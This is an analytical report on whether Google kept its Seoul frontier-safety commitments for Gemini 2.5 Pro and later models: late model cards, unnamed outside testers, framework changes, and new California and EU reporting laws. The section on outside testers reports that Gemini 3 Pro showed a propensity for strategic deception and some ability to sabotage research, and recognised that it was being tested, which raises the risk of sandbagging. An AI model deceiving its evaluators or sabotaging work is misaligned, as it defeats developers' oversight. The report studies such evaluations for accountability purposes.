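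PauseAI argues that some internal testing is not enough. The companies agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks "focused on severe risks", but the only tests Google specifically told Fortune it had completed before the release were development and assurance evaluations. The routine assurance tests cannot show whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. If Google ran its dangerous-capability tests after 25 March, it released the model based on a forecast while advertising a large advance.

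Paragraph IV of the commitments, in AGORA's copy, contains another passage that neither PauseAI nor the signatories used. In it, the companies promise to set out processes for deploying models "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". On a natural reading, Google had to reach a conclusion about severe risks before the release, not just start gathering evidence. The forecast based on Gemini 2.0 may have been that conclusion. Whether it was good enough depends on how much Google already knew about the new model, and Google has not published the dates of its tests.

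A breach of the letter of paragraph I is therefore possible, but nobody outside Google can prove it.

### Whether "as appropriate" makes outside testing optional

The words "as appropriate" in paragraph I, read literally, allow a company to release a model without outside testing. It is less clear that the company may decide what is appropriate on any grounds it likes, such as convenience or wanting to launch before a competitor.

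By Google's own standard, external testing was appropriate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said in its June technical report that its external testing programme reviews the most capable Gemini models, those with the largest jumps in capability. It had used outside testers for 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but not for the smaller Flash models.

The remaining issue is timing. Google wrote that outside testing gave it early insight into the model's abilities and helped it see whether and where the model needed safeguards. Such insight is most useful before the public has the model. But the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", so an assessment can continue after a release and include new results. Google could have used the outside findings when it prepared the June version and still stayed within the commitment's wording.

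The opening of the commitments contains a firmer pledge of "internal and external red-teaming" against severe threats, without the words "as appropriate". The pledge has no deadline, so Google kept it once outsiders had tested the May version. Critics could fairly object to Google's conduct, because red-teaming that begins after hundreds of millions of people have access loses much of its purpose, but this does not show that Google broke the text.

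UK AISI's late access also does not by itself breach paragraph I. Google's home government is the United States, so a test by the American institute, or by a private firm, would have counted equally. Neither August article includes an answer to Fortune's April question about the American institute, and the public still did not know whether the US government had seen the model.

Google's position is weaker on the spirit of the pledge. The companies agreed in Seoul that results from outside evaluations should inform their decisions. There is no sign that any such results existed when Google made its most important decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was to open it to the public.

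### Whether a late report is still public reporting

Google published its first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and its dangerous-capability results 34 days after the release. The 22-day delay matters most for the pledge in the opening of the commitments to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Google reported capabilities on the day of release, if benchmark scores count, and limitations in the model card.

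The longer delay matters more for paragraph VII, where the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. Those paragraphs include checking whether a model has crossed a threshold for severe risk and "monitoring how close" it is to doing so. Google's first model card listed the relevant tests but not their results. Readers learned on 28 April that the model had set off an alert for cyberattacks.

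Google's best argument is that the companies set no deadline for reports on individual models, and Google did publish them. A report published after a month is still public, and the final documents were fuller than those of some competitors.

Google cannot easily use the exceptions in paragraph VII to justify the delay. It said the model was experimental and did not cite risk or commercial secrecy. Describing the model was also no less dangerous in April, when Google published the results, than it had been earlier.

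The clause that allows companies' approaches to "evolve" helps Google only slightly more, because it requires a public explanation of any change. Google announced its timetable for technical reports in the first model card, but three weeks after the release and without giving reasons. Doshi had given a reason for the missing card, though in an interview with a journalist.

PauseAI can argue that when a company promises to report on the limits of its products, most listeners assume it will do so in time to inform the people who use them. If Google wanted a month or two after each release to publish its report, it could have said so when it signed, and governments could have decided whether that was acceptable. Google also chose the release date, so it could have waited until the report was ready.

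The delay broke the spirit of both promises, though not the letter, since neither set a deadline. For more than a month, people could use and build on a model that Google called its most intelligent, while the company withheld results that would have helped them judge how dangerous it might be.

Google may have kept the other part of paragraph VII, which covers sharing unpublished details with trusted actors such as its home government. Briefing American officials in March could have been enough, even if British ministers and MPs knew nothing.

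### Whether Google had to name its testers

The signatories based their main charge on paragraph VIII, where the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company can explain how outsiders take part without naming them, and Google did much of this in its June technical report. Google could also argue that paragraph VIII requires only a general account, not one for each model.

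A general account can mislead, however. Isaac and Larter's description of UK AISI's work on DeepMind's most capable models, for example, is accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it does not mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the institute after its release. If the purpose of paragraph VIII is to let outsiders judge how independent a company's safety testing is, they need to know about such exceptions.

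The charge is most persuasive on the role of governments, which come first in the companies' list of outside actors. Fortune asked Google directly about governments in April. Google could have kept its promise by answering "no" or "not yet", but it gave neither answer, and its June report did not mention a government among the testers. TIME published the answer 157 days after the release.

Google may have had reasons to stay silent. The British government treats UK AISI's access to models as commercially and security sensitive, and the institute may have preferred that Google say nothing. But read literally, the exceptions for sensitive information do not apply to paragraph VIII, and by August Google was evidently free to disclose the institute's role.

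PauseAI claimed in its briefing that Google had "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. In April this claim would have been too strong, because it rested on one unanswered question. It became easier to defend as Google kept publishing safety documents that did not mention governments. By August Google had gone five months without giving an explanation it had promised, and it is easier to argue that Google broke the letter of this paragraph than of any other. Google's defenders could still say that a late explanation fulfills the promise, and no one has the authority to rule on the point.

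DeepMind's disclosure in August corrected part of the fault by telling the public that a government institute had tested the model, roughly when, and who some of the other testers were. This also partly met the letter's third demand. But DeepMind gave no dates for the other testers, did not describe UK AISI's tests or findings, and did not say whether there were testers it had not named. It gave the information to a magazine in response to public criticism and did not include it in Google's own safety documents.

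The companies also promised in paragraph VIII to explain what role outsiders play in judging whether a safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. DeepMind's August statement did not address this, and the signatories had not asked about it. This is arguably the more important half of the promise, because an outside firm can find that a model is bad at hacking without learning whether Google set its alert thresholds at the right level or ran its tests on time.

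### Criticism from people concerned about AI safety

Some of the most detailed objections to the letter came from people who take the dangers of AI seriously. In an online discussion of TIME's article, one critic argued that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment, because neither the Seoul promise to report publicly nor a similar White House promise required a report at release. The critic saw a possible breach only of paragraph I, depending on what "assess the risks" means and what Google had done.

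The critic's larger complaint was that the demand in the letter was the wrong one. The critic argued that most of the danger comes from how a developer uses its models internally before release. For example, a company might use a powerful model to speed up its own AI research, and a report published on release day would come too late to warn anyone about that.

The critic's point is a good reason to want earlier reports as well, but a weak reason to accept late ones. The Seoul commitments cover a model's whole life, including training, so the companies had already accepted that a model can be dangerous before its release. Public access also creates additional risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off only one alert, for its potential to help human attackers, and far more potential attackers have access to a public model than to one inside Google. One person who replied to the critic added that campaigners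 had more leverage over deployment because Google had made a promise about it.

The critic also worried that if a company had to publish on the day of release, its staff might hurry the tests or neglect more useful safety research to finish the paperwork, and so preferred a deadline of a month after release. A company could avoid this pressure by postponing the release, but in a competitive market many would refuse. The letter was compatible with this proposal, because the signatories asked for a timeline without saying how short it should be. Google would have met a one-month deadline with its first model card and missed it by three days with its dangerous-capability results.

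A defender of the letter replied that the month's delay mattered mainly because it implied that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had used no outside testers at all. The defender thought DeepMind's admission about UK AISI made the case more strongly than the letter did, since the institute loses much of its purpose if it sees models only after the public does. The defender also argued that a company that had refused the institute early access had probably refused everyone else too.

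This claim goes further than the evidence. A report published late can still describe tests done early, and the defender inferred from a statement about one institute that there had been no other outside testing. But the admission did strengthen PauseAI's complaint. The signatories had accused Google of concealing whether the government was involved, and it turned out not to have been when Google released the model.

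Finally, the critic objected that Google was the wrong target. The critic thought it ranked no lower than third among developers for publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI did far worse. Joseph Miller told TIME that the campaign targeted DeepMind because it was close by. The letter's defenders gave better reasons. DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, which makes it a natural subject for British politicians. It also had a good reputation for safety, and most people did not know about the missing report, whereas few would have been surprised to hear the same about xAI.

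These are sound reasons for a small group to choose one target. But they do not show that Google was the worst offender, and someone who read only the letter could have thought it was. Singling out Google may also lead a company that publishes more than most of its competitors to conclude that campaigners will give it no credit for doing so.

After reading the replies, the critic apologised for commenting before reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. The critic still did not care much about these particular promises, while the letter's defenders thought that if Google could ignore them without consequences, other developers would treat every later safety promise the same way.

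## Google's safety reports for later models, August 2025 to November 2026

Google had begun to report faster before the parliamentarians' letter. On 1 August 2025, four weeks earlier, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several possible answers at once, and published a model card with dangerous-capability results the same day. It did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In October 2026 it published a card for Gemini 4 Argon on the day it opened the model to everyone. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in November 2026 and calls its strongest model, may be an exception to this same-day reporting.

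| Model | Public release | Model card | Days to card | Days to dangerous-capability results | Separate safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025 | 22 | 34 | Technical report after 84 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, in the Gemini app | 1 August 2025 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | 18 November 2025 | 0 | 0 | November 2025 |
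| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a preview | 19 February 2026 | 0 | 0 | None listed by July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 | 18 at most | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | None listed by 23 November 2026 | At least 13, going by Google's list | Not known | Not known |

The dates for model cards after Gemini 2.5 Pro's come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when the company published or last updated each card. A card may have come out earlier than its listed date, but not later. Google dated the Argon safety report only by month, so its results could have appeared up to 18 days after the public release.

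### Deep Think and an unfinished weapons assessment

Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an alert only for cyberattacks.

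The main evidence came from eight experts inside Google and seven from outside, who tested the model on specific attack scenarios. Google then asked them how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but thought the model was substantially more helpful than web search for some stages.

Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself. It released the model anyway, with filters to block dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human review, and a process for disabling the accounts of people who misused it. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the argument for these safeguards before the launch. In November, Google said further analysis had confirmed the model was below the CCL.

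Users could therefore read about the weapons alert on the first day, whereas they had waited 34 days to learn that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off a cyber alert. But the outside testers had not finished their work. Google gave only their interim results on weapons and cyberattacks, and no results on deceptive alignment, where it said testing was "still ongoing". It has not updated the card since 1 August 2025, so it never added their final results.

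One critic of the parliamentarians' letter had worried that a release-day deadline would make staff hurry their tests. Google met such a deadline for Deep Think by publishing incomplete results and labelling them interim. That served users better than publishing nothing, but delaying the release would have let the testers finish first.

### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a nine-page model card and a separate 25-page report on its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a table of the main results and links to the longer report. Google had published nothing comparable when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

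In the FSF report, Google first explains how it identifies severe risks and considers how a model could cause them. It then covers five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. For each, it defines the CCL, states its conclusion, and describes its own tests and those of outside groups. The rest covers checks on the tests, safeguards against misuse, and security against theft of the model. One appendix gives technical details of the cyber tests, and another examines whether the model detected that Google was testing it.

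Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the CCLs, although it again passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the set Google had used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had solved six of them. It found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's specialists thought it could probably have solved them properly. The comparison isn't exact, because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search, but fewer attempts at each challenge (75 rather than 100).

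Because the old tests had little room left to measure improvement, Google based its conclusion largely on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that completed most of an attack would still score zero but could greatly help a human attacker. Google described the results as preliminary and did not report how far the model got.

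In one of the manipulation tests, 610 people either discussed a topic with a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments about it. Google measured how far their opinions moved and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google also disclosed that in several transcripts Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, and in one it wrote that its situation was probably a test. This could undermine some of Google's other results, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous. Google looked for examples of this and found none, but said it would keep checking.

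### What outsiders did before the Gemini 3 Pro release

The report includes findings from outside groups in all five areas, and not all of them flatter Google:

- **Weapons.** The model saved time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear topics, testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels.
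- **Cyberattacks.** It was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.
- **Harm to society.** Testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy. Few of the answers were overtly harmful.
- **AI research.** It was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging research, but could not reliably carry out complex sabotage.
- **Deception.** It had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding what it did.

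Google gave no dates for the outside testing, but its account implies that much of it came before the release. The groups tested an earlier version similar to the final one. Google wrote that their findings informed its decisions on the CCLs, and that it relied on both internal and external results when it judged the model acceptable to deploy. There is no sign that any outside results existed for Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google opened that model to the public. Outside testing before release is the most important improvement in the report, though the only evidence for it is Google's own account.

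Google did not name the testers. It called them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether one group or several worked on each area. The only outside laboratory it named as running a trial was Panoplia Laboratories, which had studied whether AI models help novices with biological laboratory work. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro.

Google also wrote that the outside tests had confirmed that its approach to assessing and reducing risk was effective. This claim relates to the part of paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments that covers how outsiders help judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate. But Google drew the conclusion itself from tests of the model, and did not report asking anyone outside the company to review the framework.

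### How Google changed its framework

Gemini 3 Pro was the first flagship model that Google assessed under version 3.0 of the FSF, dated 22 September 2025. In this version, Google changed the criteria for reaching a CCL. A model previously reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less, whereas version 3.0 instead requires it to give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

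Google's reason is that a model's abilities alone poorly predict the damage people would do with it. A model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger, even if its answers are accurate. But expected harm is harder to check than a fall in cost, and Google called its estimates for weapons "highly uncertain".

The change affected Google's assessment of weapons risk. Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold in August, but Google reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not, under a framework it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of practical virology. By Google's own account, the alert disappeared at least partly because the standard had changed. Google kept its weapons safeguards in place, which limits the practical effect, but it has not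 published either threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review by frontierrisk, judged it an improvement overall. Google had added a new kind of capability level, the TCL, alongside the CCLs, and had raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and from well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. The reviewer called a new section on governance "thin" and thought the framework still relied on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

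Like *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* states that Google will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". This leaves Google much the same freedom as the words "as appropriate" in the Seoul commitments, except where a law or contract requires more.

### Less detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google's reports were still prompt in February 2026, but they contained less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives verdicts in all five risk areas for a model that Google then considered its most advanced. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on the tests and safeguards. That report, which Google wrote three months earlier, explains the methods but has no results for the newer model. In July 2026, the Gemini 3 Pro report was still the only safety report on the web page where Google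 DeepMind invites readers to see the "full results" of its tests.

The missing detail matters most for cyberattacks. Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable at these than Gemini 3 Pro and had again passed the alert threshold. It had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the older hard challenges and none of the new ones, but it gave no scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the old or new challenges, though it had said it hoped to report further on the new ones. Google also did not mention any outside testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

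The card is more informative elsewhere. The model averaged 1.27, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, where a good human solution scores 1. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google said both results were below its alert thresholds, which it still does not publish.

Google also defended testing at intervals more confidently than it had in its June 2025 report. In that report, it called later models "unlikely" to reach a CCL if the tested model stayed below the alert threshold. In the February 2026 card, it wrote that "we can assume" they will not. Google applied this assumption only where the tested model had not reached the alert threshold, and it ran extra tests for cyberattacks.

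This reasoning became more important because Google released no new Pro model for months. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a Gemini 3.5 Pro had been widely expected in June but never came out. Google instead released a series of Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) appeared in May, and cards for 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash followed on 21 July.

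Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, which covers the smallest of these models, cites the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro for frontier safety, though that evaluation was five months old. This is defensible because Flash-Lite is weaker than 3.1 Pro. Google had run a newer evaluation by late August, when its card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models cited Gemini 3.7 Flash as well as 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026).

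The Flash cards are also harder to use on their own, because readers have to assemble the information from several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for fuller information on the model's limitations and acceptable uses, two of the subjects on which the Seoul signatories promised to report publicly.

### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more gradually than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, describing it as "rolling out soon". At first, according to Mills, only a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it, and Google said it would do more testing before extending access. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and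 consumers could use the model.

The card is dated the same day as the public release. Google also published a post on the model's safety that day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The card came 13 days after the first outsiders got access to the model. But PauseAI had asked Google to count from when the public can use a model, and by that definition there was no delay.

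Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, over three times the length of the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on how well the model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. Another part covers the loss of human control and includes an assessment of how far AI has sped up AI research. Google's main findings there are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but that some parts of the work are becoming automated.

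That assessment is relevant to one critic's objection to the parliamentarians' letter, that the greatest danger comes from how developers use models internally before release. Tulsee Doshi told Axios that Google's staff had been using Argon for weeks before the announcement, many of them for their hardest coding and research problems. Google has begun to report on the risk that the critic cared about most, but only after its staff had started using the model.

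Google's record with Gemini 4 Carbon is less clear. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google made the model available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, Google's list of model cards still had no entry for it.

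The list may have been out of date, or Google may have published Carbon's safety results elsewhere, so this does not prove that the report was late. The Argon card is unlikely to include them, since Google last updated it 15 days before announcing Carbon. If there was no card for Carbon, the delay had reached 13 days, the longest for a flagship model since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay would also involve a model that Google promotes for its cybersecurity skills, the area in which Google's earlier flagship models had repeatedly set off alerts.

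### Outside assessments of Google's transparency

Independent reviewers have generally placed Google's reporting in the middle among AI developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how much detail developers published, whether they gave figures and compared them with results from people or other models, and whether they classified the results under their own safety frameworks. For biological and chemical weapons, it rated the detail in Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate", below the "high" it gave Anthropic, which had reported more than ten evaluations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published none.

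Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI companies, awards points for individual disclosures. Google earned one, for example, for naming its web crawlers and explaining how website owners can keep their material out of AI training. These points measure how open a company is about how it builds its models, but not whether it publishes safety results on time.

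When Gemini 3 Pro came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, wrote that Google had done better because it provided the model card and safety results with the release instead of a month later. But he was disappointed by how little Google had revealed about external testing, and could not understand why it had not named the testers. The improvement and the remaining complaint closely match two of PauseAI's demands.

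### A definition of deployment

PauseAI first asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google has mostly acted as if it accepted this. It released Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as previews and published their model cards at once, although in April 2025 it had cited the "experimental" label as its reason for delaying a card.

Google has come closest to a formal definition in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where it says it tests for dangerous capabilities for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". It does not explain there whether experimental releases or releases to a few trusted testers count. It also still distinguishes experimental releases from others. Its list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google says in a note beneath the list that it released that model "as an experimental model only", evidently to explain the gap. Google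 has met the first demand in practice for most flagship models, but those documents do not commit it to the definition PauseAI wanted.

### A timeline for reports

The second demand was for a published timeline covering all future models. In spring 2025 Google announced when its technical reports would appear, but it had dropped that statement by the Gemini 3 Pro card. Its cards for Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro contain no schedule, and its frontier safety web page lists only past reports.

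Since August 2025, Google has published its safety reports much sooner than a one-month deadline would have required. But it has not committed to same-day publication, and unless one of the new laws on safety reports applies, it can end the practice without announcing the change. The uncertainty over Carbon shows why PauseAI wanted a published deadline, which would let anyone tell whether the model card was late. Judging by its model cards and safety page, Google has not met this demand.

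### Named testers and dates

Google has made the least progress on the third demand, for the names of outside testers and the dates of their work.

| Model | Outside testing in Google's safety documents | Testers named there | UK AISI named there | Dates of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Findings after 84 days | None | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Interim findings | None | No | None |
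| Gemini 3 Pro | Findings in five areas | None | No | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not mentioned | None | No | None |

Google has sometimes named testers elsewhere. In its post of 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers and wrote that their work covered models "including Gemini 3". The post came 23 days after Gemini 3's release and did not specify what each had tested or when. But it shows that the testers' identities were not secret, which makes it harder to see why Google left them out of a report published weeks earlier.

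In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) went further by naming the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations as partners in an experimental test of a Flash-Lite model. The partners' questions stay inside an encrypted environment so that developers cannot use them to prepare later models for the same test. Google was therefore willing to name a government tester in advance, but the experiment involved one of its smaller models and was partly a demonstration of the method. PauseAI had asked for names and dates for every new model.

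The length of the Argon report suggests that Google now treats outside testing more seriously, but only names and dates would satisfy PauseAI. UK AISI's role also matters more than it did in 2025. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, published in September 2026, Kelly (2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. Mills mentioned the American process for Argon but not UK AISI. If leading developers no longer routinely give the institute their models, a general statement that Google works with the institute is even weaker evidence that it has examined a particular model.

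## New legal duties and PauseAI's next protests, September 2025 to December 2026

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, no law required it to publish a safety report. By December 2026, California and the European Union had binding rules on safety reports for the most advanced models, but Britain, where PauseAI had campaigned, still had none.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a month after the parliamentarians' letter. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply to developers of such models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous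 year. Google's revenue is far above that threshold.

A large developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A model card counts if it contains this information.

SB 53 also defines deployment, a term the Seoul commitments left undefined. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

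Google might have tried to use this exception in March 2025, since Tulsee Doshi had described experimental releases as a way to gather feedback and improve a model. That description fits a model lent to selected testers much better than one offered to paying subscribers on the first day and to every user of the Gemini app four days later. The argument would have weakened further on 4 April, when Google began selling access to developers.

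If SB 53 had been in force, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report would very probably have been unlawful, provided the model was above the 10^26 threshold. Outsiders cannot be sure it was, because Google does not appear to have published how much computing power it used. Even a model that leads the performance rankings falls outside the law if it is below the threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, state officials must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

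Google would have remained in breach at least until 28 April, when it published a fuller model card, because the card of 16 April had no results from the dangerous-capability tests.

SB 53 might not have required Google to report the most important result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its only alert, which was for the help it could give to human hackers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Read literally, this definition does not cover helping human hackers.

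SB 53 does not require outside testing either, and a developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside testers. The law also does not directly require tests on every new model. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, so Google could rely on an older model's results if its framework allowed this. But it would have to summarise whatever assessment it had made. If such a summary had been required in March 2025, it might have shown whether Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests or was relying on its forecast from Gemini 2.0.

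Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their reports, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. The Seoul commitments have no such condition. Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If this rule had applied in August 2025, it might have covered DeepMind's statement that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, because the statement didn't mention that the institute received the model only after its release, though Google could have answered that the statement was accurate.

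The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Google. Only California's Attorney General can sue, so PauseAI could not have brought a case itself. Still, a court's finding that Google had broken the law would be harder to dismiss than an accusation from campaigners.

One critic of the parliamentarians' letter had argued that most of the danger comes from how developers use models internally. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send summaries of any assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law.

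### The EU's AI Act

The EU's rules cover more models than California's. They apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules almost certainly cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code named it as an example of a covered model in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

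The AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks. The details are in the voluntary code. A company can follow it or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign the code.

Signatories promise to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. They also have to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model is on the market. They can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they promptly send an interim version that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

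The "experimental" label would not have helped Google here. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the course of a commercial activity, "whether for payment or free of charge". Access through an app or a programming interface is enough.

If the code had applied in March 2025, and Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the EU on the day of its release, Google would have had to send the AI Office a Model Report by 25 March, or by 15 April with the full extension. It would not have owed the report to the public. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no separate deadline for the summary. Releasing the model without a public report would therefore not automatically have broken the EU's rules, but releasing it before finishing the risk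 assessment would have broken the code and probably the Act.

Nobody outside Google knows whether it did that. A regulator could have found out under the EU rules, because the AI Office can ask for a company's test results and records of its key decisions. The code is also firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside testing, because a signatory must include any available reports from independent evaluators in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality, or justify not using any. British politicians have no right to see these documents.

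The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, the limit would be billions of euros. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

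| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began | May 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| When a report is due | No deadline | By deployment | By market release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Who receives it | The public, with exceptions | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
| Outside testing | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Summarise the extent of it | Include available reports or justify having none |
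| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The March 2025 release broke neither law, because California had not yet passed SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August. The EU has given developers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

SB 53 may apply to Google's later releases. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published after the law took effect, did not mention outside testing. If the model is above California's threshold, Google should have summarised how far outsiders were involved, in the card or elsewhere on its website. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of cybersecurity defenders 13 days before it published that model's card. PauseAI wanted to count deployment from when the public gets access, but under SB 53 it can begin with a single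 outside customer. Whether Google published the card too late depends on Argon's size, on whether the defenders were mainly using the model or evaluating it, and on what else Google had published by then.

### Britain in December 2026

The British government still relied on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no safety evidence before release. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee UK AISI access to new models before release. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had been released without that access.

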